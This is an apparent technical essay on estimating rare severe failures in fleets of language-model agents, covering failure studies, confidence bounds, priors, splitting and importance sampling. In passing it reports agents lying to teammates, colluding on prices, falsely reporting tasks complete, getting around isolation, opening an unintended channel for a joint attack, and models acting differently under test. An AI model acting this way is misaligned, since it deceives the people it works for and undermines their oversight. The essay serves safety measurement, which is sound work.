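The waiting times in the stag hunt depend on error rates that nobody has measured. However, several research groups have counted failures in fleets of language-model agents and reported how many runs they made. Failure rates above 20% are common in their results, but nearly all the failures are small or simulated.

### Ordinary failures

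In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (full logs of what the agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building fleets. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Six of the systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Each system had different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems.

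The researchers sorted the failures into 14 modes, which they identified by closely reading 150 of the traces. Agents repeated finished steps, did not notice that a task was over, or skipped the final check. About a third of the recorded faults arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it.

This is a useful baseline for everyday failure, but we can learn little from it about rare, severe failures, because the usual result was only a wrong or unfinished answer. Researchers also choose benchmark tasks hard enough to separate good systems from bad ones, so a 60% failure rate may be due to the difficulty of the tasks as much as to the fleet.

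Newer models still fail often in workflows built to expose a weakness. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, analysed 1,158 runs of five simulated office workflows, each with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| What went wrong | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service agents' payments to one customer together broke a company cap | 47 of 60 | 78% |
| Restricted information reached someone with no right to it | 70 of 90 | 78% |
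| A contract went to a reviewer who lacked the relevant policy | 149 of 240 | 62% |
| A customer got a false statement about a discount's approval | 38 of 150 | 25% |
| A reviewer wrongly blamed a supplier because a powerful executive did | 24 of 120 | 20% |

In the contract workflow, 62% of runs chose the wrong reviewer, but the whole chain of errors carried through to approval in only 6 of the 240 runs (2.5%). Faulty steps can therefore be many times more common than harmful outcomes, so an operator has to decide which of the two a "failure rate" refers to.

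### Collusion and conformity

Some group misbehaviour is also common in the laboratory. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 scenarios and concluded that collusion and conformity arise frequently and are not pathological cases.

In one market experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 a unit. In each of ten rounds, every agent set a price and could message the others, and the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed high. Collusion occurred in 1 of 5 runs with a plain prompt, in none of 5 when the prompt included advice to value long-term returns, and in 3 of 5 when it also gave the sellers a patient, long-term personality.

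With five runs per prompt, these rates are very uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 45% for the prompt that produced no collusion, and anywhere from about 15% to 95% for the prompt that produced it in three runs. Even if the personality had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The experiment does show that agents can collude without being explicitly told to.

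In another scenario, one drone could see a whole map and told a second drone which squares to explore and what they were worth. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second, and the second drone had no way to check the reports. The first drone misreported values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. That rate applies to a situation the researchers had built, in which the drone could benefit from lying.

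Agents conformed in group discussions, where the majority's view tended to prevail even when the moderator initially opposed it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect this in any fleet that makes decisions through repeated rounds of open discussion. Conformity could contribute to severe failures, because a fleet that relies on one dissenting agent to stop a bad action may lose that protection. But these scenarios were simulated, and the losses were points, prices and wrong verdicts.

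### Faults and attacks added on purpose

Researchers can also introduce communication faults deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends this because many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems. One wrote code (164 tasks), one answered questions about tables (400) and one shopped on a simulated website (251). Each ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, an older and weaker model. For the tasks that a system had solved without a fault, the researchers measured the share it still solved with one.

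The coding system was built to filter out duplicated, looping and misdirected messages, and it solved more than 93% of the tasks in which they occurred. But it solved none when the researchers told its agents to trust one another unconditionally and then planted errors.

Under the same "blind trust" fault, the table system still solved 70.6% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5, the stronger model, followed the corrupted instruction more faithfully and so let the planted errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed it and checked anyway.

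These scores probably overstate the damage a little, because each task ran only once and a system that solves a task on one attempt may fail on the next even without a fault. This matters most for the shopping system, which solved only about a third of its tasks to begin with.

The larger problem is that injection measures only half of what an operator needs. For faults that do not overlap, the chance of a severe loss is

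$$P(\text{loss})=\sum_f P(f)\,P(\text{loss}\mid f),$$

where $f$ runs over the types of fault, including the case of no fault. Injection estimates the second factor. Suppose that a fault ruins 94% of the runs it affects. If it occurs naturally in 1 run out of 1,000, it ruins about 1 run in 1,070. If it occurs in 1 run out of a million, it ruins about 1 run in 1.07 million. The injection experiment would look identical in both cases.

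Deliberate attacks have the same limitation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers documented eleven cases of failure and at least ten significant security breaches. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and, on another occasion, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

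The coordination failures were milder. The researchers tried four times to trap agents in an endless loop. In the first attempt, the agent stopped by itself. In the second, it left two programs running with no end condition. In the third, two agents had a confused conversation that ended after about six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, and they did for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the loss was trivial.

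An earlier loop was a false alarm. The owner panicked and shut one agent down, but it turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. So even when people watch failures closely, the count depends on someone working out afterwards what happened.

Shapira and colleagues state that they aimed to show that weaknesses exist, not to estimate failure rates. Their setting was more realistic than the others, but its users were twenty experts trying to cause trouble, not a sample of ordinary users. The researchers also chose how many attempts to make each day.

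None of these studies gives the rate of severe failures in deployment. Measuring it would require ordinary tasks, faults and attacks that occur as often as they do in practice, and real losses. It would also require far more runs. If a disaster occurs once in 100,000 fleet-runs, a study as large as that of Ma and colleagues would have a 99% chance of including no disasters.

### The rule of three

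Unlike these researchers, most operators have a long record of ordinary runs without a disaster and want to know what that record proves.

Suppose that each fleet-run has the same probability $p$ of a severe failure and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without one is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If $p$ is large, a long clean record is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of such a record drops to 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

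$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a fleet completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The table applies the rule to a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day. The last column shows how often Fleet B, the imaginary fleet with one disaster in 100,000 runs, would pass each test.

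| Clean fleet-runs | 95% upper bound | Time needed | Chance that Fleet B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 minutes | 99.98% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 hours | 97% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 days | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 300 days | 1 in 10 trillion |

The first row is close to a real case. Ma and colleagues had AI agents diagnose and repair their five workflows, then ran each repaired version 20 times. The targeted failure did not recur in four of the five workflows. That is a large improvement where the original rate was 78%, but each of the four could still fail in up to 14% of runs.

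After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.1%, so 0.1% is an upper bound, not an estimate. Clean runs also put no limit on how severe a failure could be. An operator who had seen 3,000 clean runs of Fleet B could not rule out a disaster rate of 0.1%. Because Fleet B loses 100,000 units in each disaster, that rate would mean an average loss of 100 units per run, a hundred times its true average.

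If the operator sees exactly one severe failure in $n$ runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises modestly, from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Showing a rate below one in a million would then take about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million. If the operator fixes the cause, the repaired fleet is strictly speaking a new fleet, so the count of runs restarts at zero, and the operator can't discard the failure while keeping the clean runs.

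The bound also assumes that clean runs had no severe failures, including unnoticed ones. If the operator detects only a fraction $d$ of severe failures, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm eleven days after its agents first got around their isolation, and until then those runs would have counted as clean. Agents' own reports are weak evidence too. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

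A clean record is evidence only about the kinds of failure that someone checked for. In the 100 runs of repaired workflows, the targeted failures appeared only three times, but a fresh audit of the same runs turned up 30 other findings, including 14 related interaction risks and 14 operational failures.

### One hundred agents, one observation

Suppose a fleet of 100 agents completes 3,000 runs without losing half its agents at once. The operator might multiply the two numbers, claim 300,000 clean agent-runs and put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 100,000.

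That is wrong by a factor of 100. The event happens to the fleet as a whole, so each fleet-run counts as one observation. The record therefore contains 3,000 observations, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

The earlier example shows why, because its shared trigger makes about 90 of the 100 agents fail together. If the trigger occurs once in 10,000 runs, ten times as often as the operator's claimed bound allows, the fleet still has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without it. Watching more agents in those runs wouldn't help, because the trigger would be absent for all of them.

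The 300,000 agent-runs are useful for a different question, which is how often a single agent fails. With the original trigger, the correlation between agents was 0.08, so the runs estimate the average failure rate only about as precisely as 34,000 independent agent-runs would.

Fleet-runs may not be independent either. A faulty model update or a broken tool can stay in place all day and affect every run. If the operator makes all 3,000 runs over three days, they have only three observations of whatever varies from day to day. By the exact formula, three clean days are consistent with up to 63% of days being bad.

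### What prior belief can add

Waiting for millions of clean runs is often impractical. Simulation methods can reduce the number needed. An operator may also know things about a fleet that its test record does not show, and can use Bayesian statistics to include that knowledge. The operator starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate is before testing, and updates it as runs come in.

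*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how far testing can show that software is reliable. It considers software such as airliner flight controls, where the target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a single system for that long.

They pointed out that an observer with no strong prior opinion who has watched a system run for some time without failure should give it only about an even chance of running equally long again. The same result is easy to derive for fleet-runs. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

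$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With $n$ and $m$ both 3,000, this is 50%. At 10,000 runs a day, the probability of a year without a severe failure is less than 1 in 1,000.

A uniform prior is pessimistic because it treats a failure rate above 50% as being as likely as one below, so an operator may reasonably start with more confidence. One family of priors has the same effect as adding imaginary clean runs to the record. To conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million after only 3,000 real runs, the operator would need a prior equivalent to about 2.99 million imaginary ones, which would make up 99.9% of the evidence.

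Littlewood and Strigini essentially concluded that a short test of aircraft software can confirm an extreme reliability claim only for someone who nearly believed it already. They also judged that other grounds for confidence, such as experience with similar products, redundant designs and formal proofs, could not at the time justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

A prior can still be useful when it concerns a specific danger. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a fleet contains a certain flaw, and that the flaw would cause a disaster once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability that the fleet is free of the flaw rises to 95%. If the flaw would cause a disaster only once in 100,000 runs, the same record raises that probability to just 50.7%. Clean runs do little to rule out a flaw unless it would probably have caused a disaster within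 that many runs.

Operators can probably make the best use of prior knowledge by closing off routes to failure. If no agent in the fleet has permission to delete a database, they don't need millions of runs to learn how often agents would delete one. They then need evidence that the permissions work, which is a narrower claim and easier to test.

### When the fleet changes

All these calculations assume that future runs resemble past ones. This assumption is unusually weak for AI agents because operators often change the model, the tools and the work.

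Changing the model can overturn earlier results. The table system's survival rate under the "blind trust" fault fell from 70.6% with one model to 6.3% with a newer one. The newer model solved more tasks in normal conditions, so an operator who compared only normal performance would have expected the update to be an improvement. In the five workflows that Ma and colleagues tested, some models broke the payment cap in every run and others in a third of runs, and no model was the safest in all five. They ran each model only a few times, but their results don't support the idea that a good record in one respect carries over to another. An update can also make a bad record obsolete, since Anthropic's migration conflicts ended in a truce far more often with its newest model than with older ones.

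The software around a model changes as well. Shapira and colleagues upgraded their agents' software partway through an experiment that lasted only two weeks. The upgrade fixed some of the scheduled tasks that had often failed to run. Repairs like this can add risk, because an agent whose scheduled tasks run can keep acting when nobody is watching.

Adding tools or connections can do more damage than the size of the change suggests. In the branching model, doubling the number of agents that read each message can make large cascades fairly common in a fleet that almost never had them. A long clean record from before the change would be accurate but give no warning of these cascades.

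A bound calculated from clean runs can also be too low if the workload changes. Suppose that 1% of a fleet's past jobs were single large tasks like the one that stalled Carlini's sixteen agents, and the rest were lists of small separate tasks. Three thousand clean runs would include only 30 of the large tasks, so the failure rate on those could still be as high as about 10%. If half of next month's jobs are large, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5%, almost 50 times the bound the operator calculated from the full record. Waymo's cars had also coped with smaller power cuts before a larger one stalled them.

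Moving from testing to deployment can also change how agents behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If agents behave better when a situation looks like a test, clean test runs are weaker evidence of how they will behave in deployment, and repeating the same test will not fix this.

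One compromise after an update is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. With 3 million clean runs before the update and 100,000 after it, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in a million if the old runs keep their full weight, 1 in 133,000 if they are weighted at 10%, and 1 in 33,000 if they are weighted at zero. The weight is a judgement about how much the update changed, and the clean runs contain almost no information about that.

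Frequent updates limit what an operator can show from clean runs alone. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day and changes its model or tools every month completes only about 300,000 runs between changes. If runs from before a change don't count as evidence about the changed fleet, the operator can never show that the rate of severe failure is below 1 in 100,000, however many years pass without a disaster. At that rate, the fleet would have about 36 disasters a year.

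## How can simulation estimate failures too rare to observe?

Simulation can get around the shortage of clean runs, because a simulator can run many copies of the fleet at once and a simulated disaster harms nobody. The simplest method is to simulate the whole fleet from start to finish many times and count the failures.

Suppose each of $N$ independent runs fails with probability $p$. The fraction of runs that fail equals $p$ on average, and its relative standard error (its standard deviation divided by $p$) is

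$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

If each run fails with probability $p$, then $N$ runs produce $Np$ failures on average. Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about $100/p$ runs. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, that is 10 million runs, which would cost $100 million if each run costs $10 in model use. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure would put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on $p$, but would not give an estimate of it.

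Multilevel splitting and importance sampling can reach the same precision as direct simulation with far fewer runs. Both estimate how often a failure happens, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for likely ways it could happen.

### Multilevel splitting

A fleet usually passes through milder trouble before a disaster. Multilevel splitting saves the runs that get into trouble and restarts each of them many times. The operator chooses a progress score, which measures how close the fleet is to failure, and a series of rising levels $L_1,\dots,L_K$, the last of which is the failure itself. A run can't reach a level without passing the ones before it, so

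$$P(\text{failure})=P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

Each factor is much larger than the product and so much easier to estimate.

Take a fleet of 100 agents in which the failure is losing 50 agents at once. The score is the number of failed agents, and the levels are 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50. Suppose a run that has reached one level has a 0.1 chance of reaching the next. The probability of failure is then $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. The procedure is:

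1. Start 4,500 runs, and stop each one when five agents have failed or the run ends. About 450 runs reach five failed agents. Save the complete state of each at that moment.
2. Start 4,500 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each, and stop them at ten failed agents. Again about 450 get there.
3. Do the same for 20, 35 and 50 agents.
4. Multiply the five fractions.

If the counts were 468, 441, 455, 430 and 462, the estimate would be 1.01 in 100,000. The copies of a saved state diverge only if something after the restart is random, such as the models' wording or the order in which messages arrive.

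With $n$ runs per level, each fraction has a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1n)$, or $9/n$. For small errors, the relative variances of independent factors add, so the product of the five fractions has a relative variance of about $45/n$. A 10% error corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, which gives $n=4{,}500$. The estimate takes 22,500 partial runs instead of 10 million full ones and costs at most $225,000 at $10 a run.

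The saving in runs grows as failures get rarer. For a failure that happens once in a billion runs, plain simulation needs about 100 billion runs, while simulation with nine levels needs about 73,000 partial runs by the same calculation.

These figures are based on the idealised assumptions that the fractions are independent and that every state saved at a level is equally dangerous. In practice, ten runs from one saved state share a history, and some states are much closer to failure than others. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests 20,000 runs per level for a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or about 100,000 runs in total. That is still a hundredth of what plain simulation needs.

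Splitting can also produce an exceedance curve. If the score is the loss so far, multiplying the first $k$ fractions gives the probability that a run loses at least the amount at level $k$.

### Choosing a progress score

The ideal score would be the probability that the run will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far. But at the start of a run this probability is $p$, so calculating the score would already solve the problem, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Operators therefore have to use a substitute. For an overload, the obvious candidate is queue length. For a cascade, it is the number of agents affected, and for agents with incompatible tasks, it might be the number of unresolved conflicts.

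A score may not track every route to failure. Suppose the fleet of 100 agents can fail in two ways, each once in 100,000 runs. Failures may spread gradually from agent to agent, or a shared login may expire and stop all the agents at once. The number of failed agents is a good score for the gradual route, but it stays at zero until the login expires, so splitting doesn't make the sudden route more common. The chance that the sudden route appears among the first 4,500 runs is about 4%.

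In the other 96% of cases, the operator gets an estimate near 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. If the login expires in one of the 4,500 runs, the estimate is about 23 in 100,000, more than ten times the true rate. The method is right on average, but an operator who makes a single estimate will probably get the low figure and have no reason to doubt it.

*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) explains that splitting also fails for many systems in which a rare combination of timers causes the failure, for instance when parts must break in a particular order. The paper works backwards from the failure to calculate a score that also accounts for the time left on each timer. The AWS outage was a failure of this kind. A count of broken servers or waiting requests would probably have shown nothing unusual until the live address was gone, because the danger came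 from one slow program's outdated check.

Besides the score, the placement of the levels strongly affects efficiency, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). If almost no run can get from one level to the next, that step is as hard to estimate as the original failure. Levels that are too easy can also cause problems if each success produces a fixed number of copies. If half the runs pass each level and each success makes ten copies, the number of runs grows fivefold per level and more than 3,000-fold over five levels. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, consider this growth the method's most troubling weakness and derive a condition on the score that prevents it. Using the same number of runs at every level, as in the example, also avoids the problem.

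### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of a run $x$, $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation, and $h(x)$ a function that equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x p(x)h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=E_q[w(x)h(x)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

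The operator samples runs from the altered simulation, gives each failed run the weight $w$, and averages over all the runs. If the alteration makes a failed run 1,000 times more likely, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered simulation can produce every failure that the real fleet can.

Suppose a faulty update reaches the fleet in 1 run out of 100,000 and causes a disaster 90% of the time. The operator simulates a fleet that gets the faulty update in half its runs, so each run with the update has a weight of 1/50,000. Out of 1,000 runs, about 450 end in disaster. The estimate is $450/(1{,}000\times 50{,}000)$, or 0.9 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 3.5%. This is fault injection with a correction for how often the fault occurs in practice. The operator needs a separate estimate of that rate.

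The example works well because it changes one random event. If the failure comes from the agents' own choices, the operator may have to alter thousands of decisions, and the weight is then a product over all of them:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{p(a_t\mid\text{history})}{q(a_t\mid\text{history})},$$

where $a_t$ is the decision at step $t$.

Suppose a fleet-run contains 5,000 agent decisions, and altering each one adds 0.01 to the variance of the logarithm of the weight. Each alteration is small, typically raising or lowering the probability of the chosen action by about 10%. The total variance of the logarithm is 50. Because the logarithm is a sum of many small terms, it is roughly normal, so the weight is roughly log-normal, with an average of 1 and a relative variance of $e^{50}-1$.

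| Decisions altered | Variance of the log-weight | Relative variance of the weight | Runs for a 10% error in the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 500 | 5 | 147 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 5,000 | 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $5\times10^{23}$ |

With 5,000 altered decisions, half the runs have a weight below 1 in 70 billion. The weights still average 1 because some runs have enormous weights, but these runs are so rare that the operator will never see one. The estimate is therefore almost always far too low. Dean and Dupuis warn that importance sampling can be much worse than plain simulation, and that the problem may not show until after massive amounts of data have been generated. In ordinary splitting no weight exceeds 1, which limits the damage a bad design can do.

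The calculation assumes that the weights vary for reasons unrelated to failure. A perfect alteration would give every failed run the same weight, and the estimate would then have no error, however many decisions each run involved. But constructing it requires knowing the failure probability in advance. A more practical approach is to alter only a few things, such as faults in the environment or one agent's early decisions. This keeps the weights from varying much, but it makes failures more common only if they start in those places.

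### Rare outputs of single language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used both methods to estimate how often a random input would make a language model output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. For each combination of model and input type, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

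Importance sampling generally did best. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, also beat plain sampling. Extrapolation has the advantage of not needing an input that causes the failure. However, the better of the two extrapolation methods treats two parts of the activations as independent, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this method overestimates the rarest probabilities.

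Later studies looked at safety failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's answers to the same request vary at random. Five fairly small open models were each given 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

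To estimate such probabilities, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations towards compliance with harmful requests. They then sampled answers from this version and reweighted them. They kept the weights from becoming extreme partly by switching back to the original model after the first part of an answer. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

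The brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. When another model rephrased a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Agents in a fleet constantly write new inputs for one another, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk over a whole run.

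Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events using iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because the researchers could calculate its true probability without waiting for the token to appear. For such events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. Single estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

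Training the altered model requires a signal of what leads towards the event. Like a progress score, this signal can miss a route to the event. The altered model may then almost never take that route, and the observed weights can still look normal. Yang and colleagues recommend a signal that is too broad over one that is too narrow. To study agents that gain extra permissions and then delete data, one could encourage every delete command, including those issued without the extra permissions. The irrelevant runs waste computing time but don't cause a route to be missed.

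Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a form of splitting to text. They paused partly written answers at intervals and sorted them into groups. They then copied answers in sparse groups and removed some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights to compensate. In one test, a small story-writing model continued an innocent opening about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, and about 1.2 in 100,000 continuations were toxic.

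| How Liu and colleagues grouped unfinished stories | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 times |
| By a toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times |
| By the model's activations at first, then by the toxicity score | up to 2.16 times |

The toxicity score performed badly because an unfinished story often shows no sign that it will turn toxic. Its poor performance is direct evidence that using a plausible score can be worse than using none. Even the best grouping only doubled the efficiency, compared with a saving of more than 400 times in the idealised example. The reference figure is uncertain by about 28% because it is based on around 13 toxic stories in a million.

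Splitting has an advantage that may matter for fleets: an operator whose definition of a severe failure changes can reuse existing samples. When Liu and colleagues later broadened their definition of a toxic story, the splitting samples they already had still gave estimates close to the truth, mostly within a few per cent. At the broadest definition, samples from two methods that steer the model towards the event missed more than half of the newly defined failures.

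Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the model's activations, using the same test tokens as Wu and Hilton. Their score was how far the target token fell below the model's most likely token. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Splitting was less biased than extrapolation, but extrapolation did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An operator who fears a catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the risk.

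Some of the splitting estimates were much too low. Parulekar and Liu traced the clearest cases to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, which didn't match the model's real behaviour in the tail. More sampling from the fitted distribution would not have fixed this.

### What a fleet version would need

These studies all estimate how a single model behaves, mostly when it writes one short answer. Wang and colleagues use "fleet" to mean a large population of users who each query the same model. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a group of interacting language-model agents.

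The closest work concerns vehicles. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) applies a related method to cars that react to one another, and *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies splitting to aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers test those systems with importance sampling. These methods suit vehicles because their motion follows known physical laws and the distance between them is a natural progress score, whereas a fleet of software agents has no comparable laws or natural score.

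Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations, in which a simulated user replies to the model and the weights multiply over the turns. Replacing the user with other agents would extend the method to fleets, but the weights would then multiply over every agent's decisions, and the variance would explode as described above. Splitting looks more promising for long fleet runs, because the agents always behave as they normally would. Splitting has at least three practical requirements.

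To restart a simulation from a saved point, the simulator must save the whole fleet's state at one moment, including what every agent has read, all files and running programs, and any undelivered messages. Software for single agents already does part of this. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and its virtual computer's files after every turn. To keep this simple, the system bans background programs, so it could not run the polling programs that flooded the queue in Anthropic's experiment.

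The system in *Planarian* (2026) also saves running programs and the affected state of remote services, and can start several branches from one saved point. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) leaves outside services as they are and deliberately drops an agent's pending actions when it copies the agent. Such a copy would be a poor starting point for splitting, because the dropped actions might have been about to cause the failure.

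The speed of restarts is less of an obstacle. *DeltaBox* (2026) includes a comparison in which restoring one kind of virtual machine takes 120 to 700 milliseconds. At that speed, restoring 100 agents for each of the 18,000 restarts in the five-level example would take at most about 15 days of machine time, which could be split across many machines.

The agents need a **simulated environment**, with imitation tools, users and outside services that respond realistically even when the agents do something unusual. Huang and colleagues used a deterministic environment for their collusion and conformity scenarios so that they could repeat them exactly. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026), which searches through the likely runs of a single agent, also assumes that the agent's actions fully determine the environment's responses. That assumption is reasonable for many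 questions, but a race condition like the one at AWS depends on unpredictable delays, so a simulator with fixed delays might never produce it.

When failures are very rare, the program that judges the simulated runs must raise false alarms even less often than the fleet fails. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 ends in a real disaster, and the program also flags 1 harmless run in 10,000 as a disaster. The estimated rate will be about 11 in 100,000, and ten of every eleven flagged runs will be false alarms.

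Judges can also miss failures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes grading each run twice, once with the task's ordinary test and once with a fuller check of the databases, the log of the agent's requests and its messages. A run can pass the ordinary test even when the fuller check finds failures. The fuller check may be too slow to repeat at every step. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests steering the sampling with a quantity that is easier to compute and correlated with the real target. A fleet operator could use queue length to steer the sampling and run the fuller check only on finished runs.

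### A precise estimate can still be wrong

The error margin on a simulated estimate accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between the simulator and the real fleet.

In the earlier example of 100 agents, the shared trigger raises the chance of losing at least half the fleet from about 6 in $10^{72}$ to about 1 in 1,000. If a simulator left out the trigger but matched each agent's real failure rate exactly, a good splitting algorithm could estimate the first probability to within 10% and still understate the real one by a factor of about $10^{68}$.

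Less extreme omissions matter too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three agents that work on the same task and a voting program that combines their answers. The system fails if the voter fails or at least two agents fail, and some of each agent's failures can come from a cause that makes all three fail. Suppose each agent fails 1% of the time, a tenth of those failures are shared, and the voter fails once in 1,000 uses. The system then fails about 22 times in 10,000. A simulator with a perfect voter and independent agents would give about 3 in 10,000. Adding agents cannot bring the system's real failure rate below the voter's.

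A simulator may also leave out a channel between agents. A simulator built from OpenAI's design for its hacking test would have run each agent separately and estimated the chance of a joint attack through a message board as zero. The agents created the channel themselves, so even a complete diagram of the intended connections would have omitted it. To reveal such a channel, a simulator would have to copy the real network and its weaknesses in enough detail to give the agents the same chances to find one. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which presents a method for calculating an AI agent's remaining risk from its possible paths to failure, states that its central theorem does not yet cover multi-agent settings.

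Operators can partly check a simulator against live data. In the five-level example, 10% of runs reach five failed agents, 1% reach ten and 0.1% reach twenty. A real fleet that makes 100 runs a day should therefore reach five failed agents about ten times a day, ten about once a day and twenty about once every ten days. If the real rates are very different, the simulator is wrong. Matching rates would support the first three factors, but the last two, which cover the rise from 20 failed agents to 50, would still depend almost entirely on the simulator. The check also can't detect sudden failures, such as the expired login, that skip the milder levels.

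It therefore makes sense to repeat the estimate under different assumptions and report the range. Suppose the simulator gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, but the operator suspects that it omits a shared trigger. If that trigger always causes a disaster and occurs between once in a million runs and once in 10,000, the true rate is between 1.1 and 11 in 100,000. That tenfold range is much wider than the 10% sampling error, and running more simulations would not narrow it.

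## How are the likeliest routes to failure found and explained?

To decide what to fix, an operator needs to know how the fleet fails as well as how often. Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to look for likely failures before they happen. Attribution methods start from a failure that has already happened and divide the responsibility among agents and actions.

### Searching for the most probable failure

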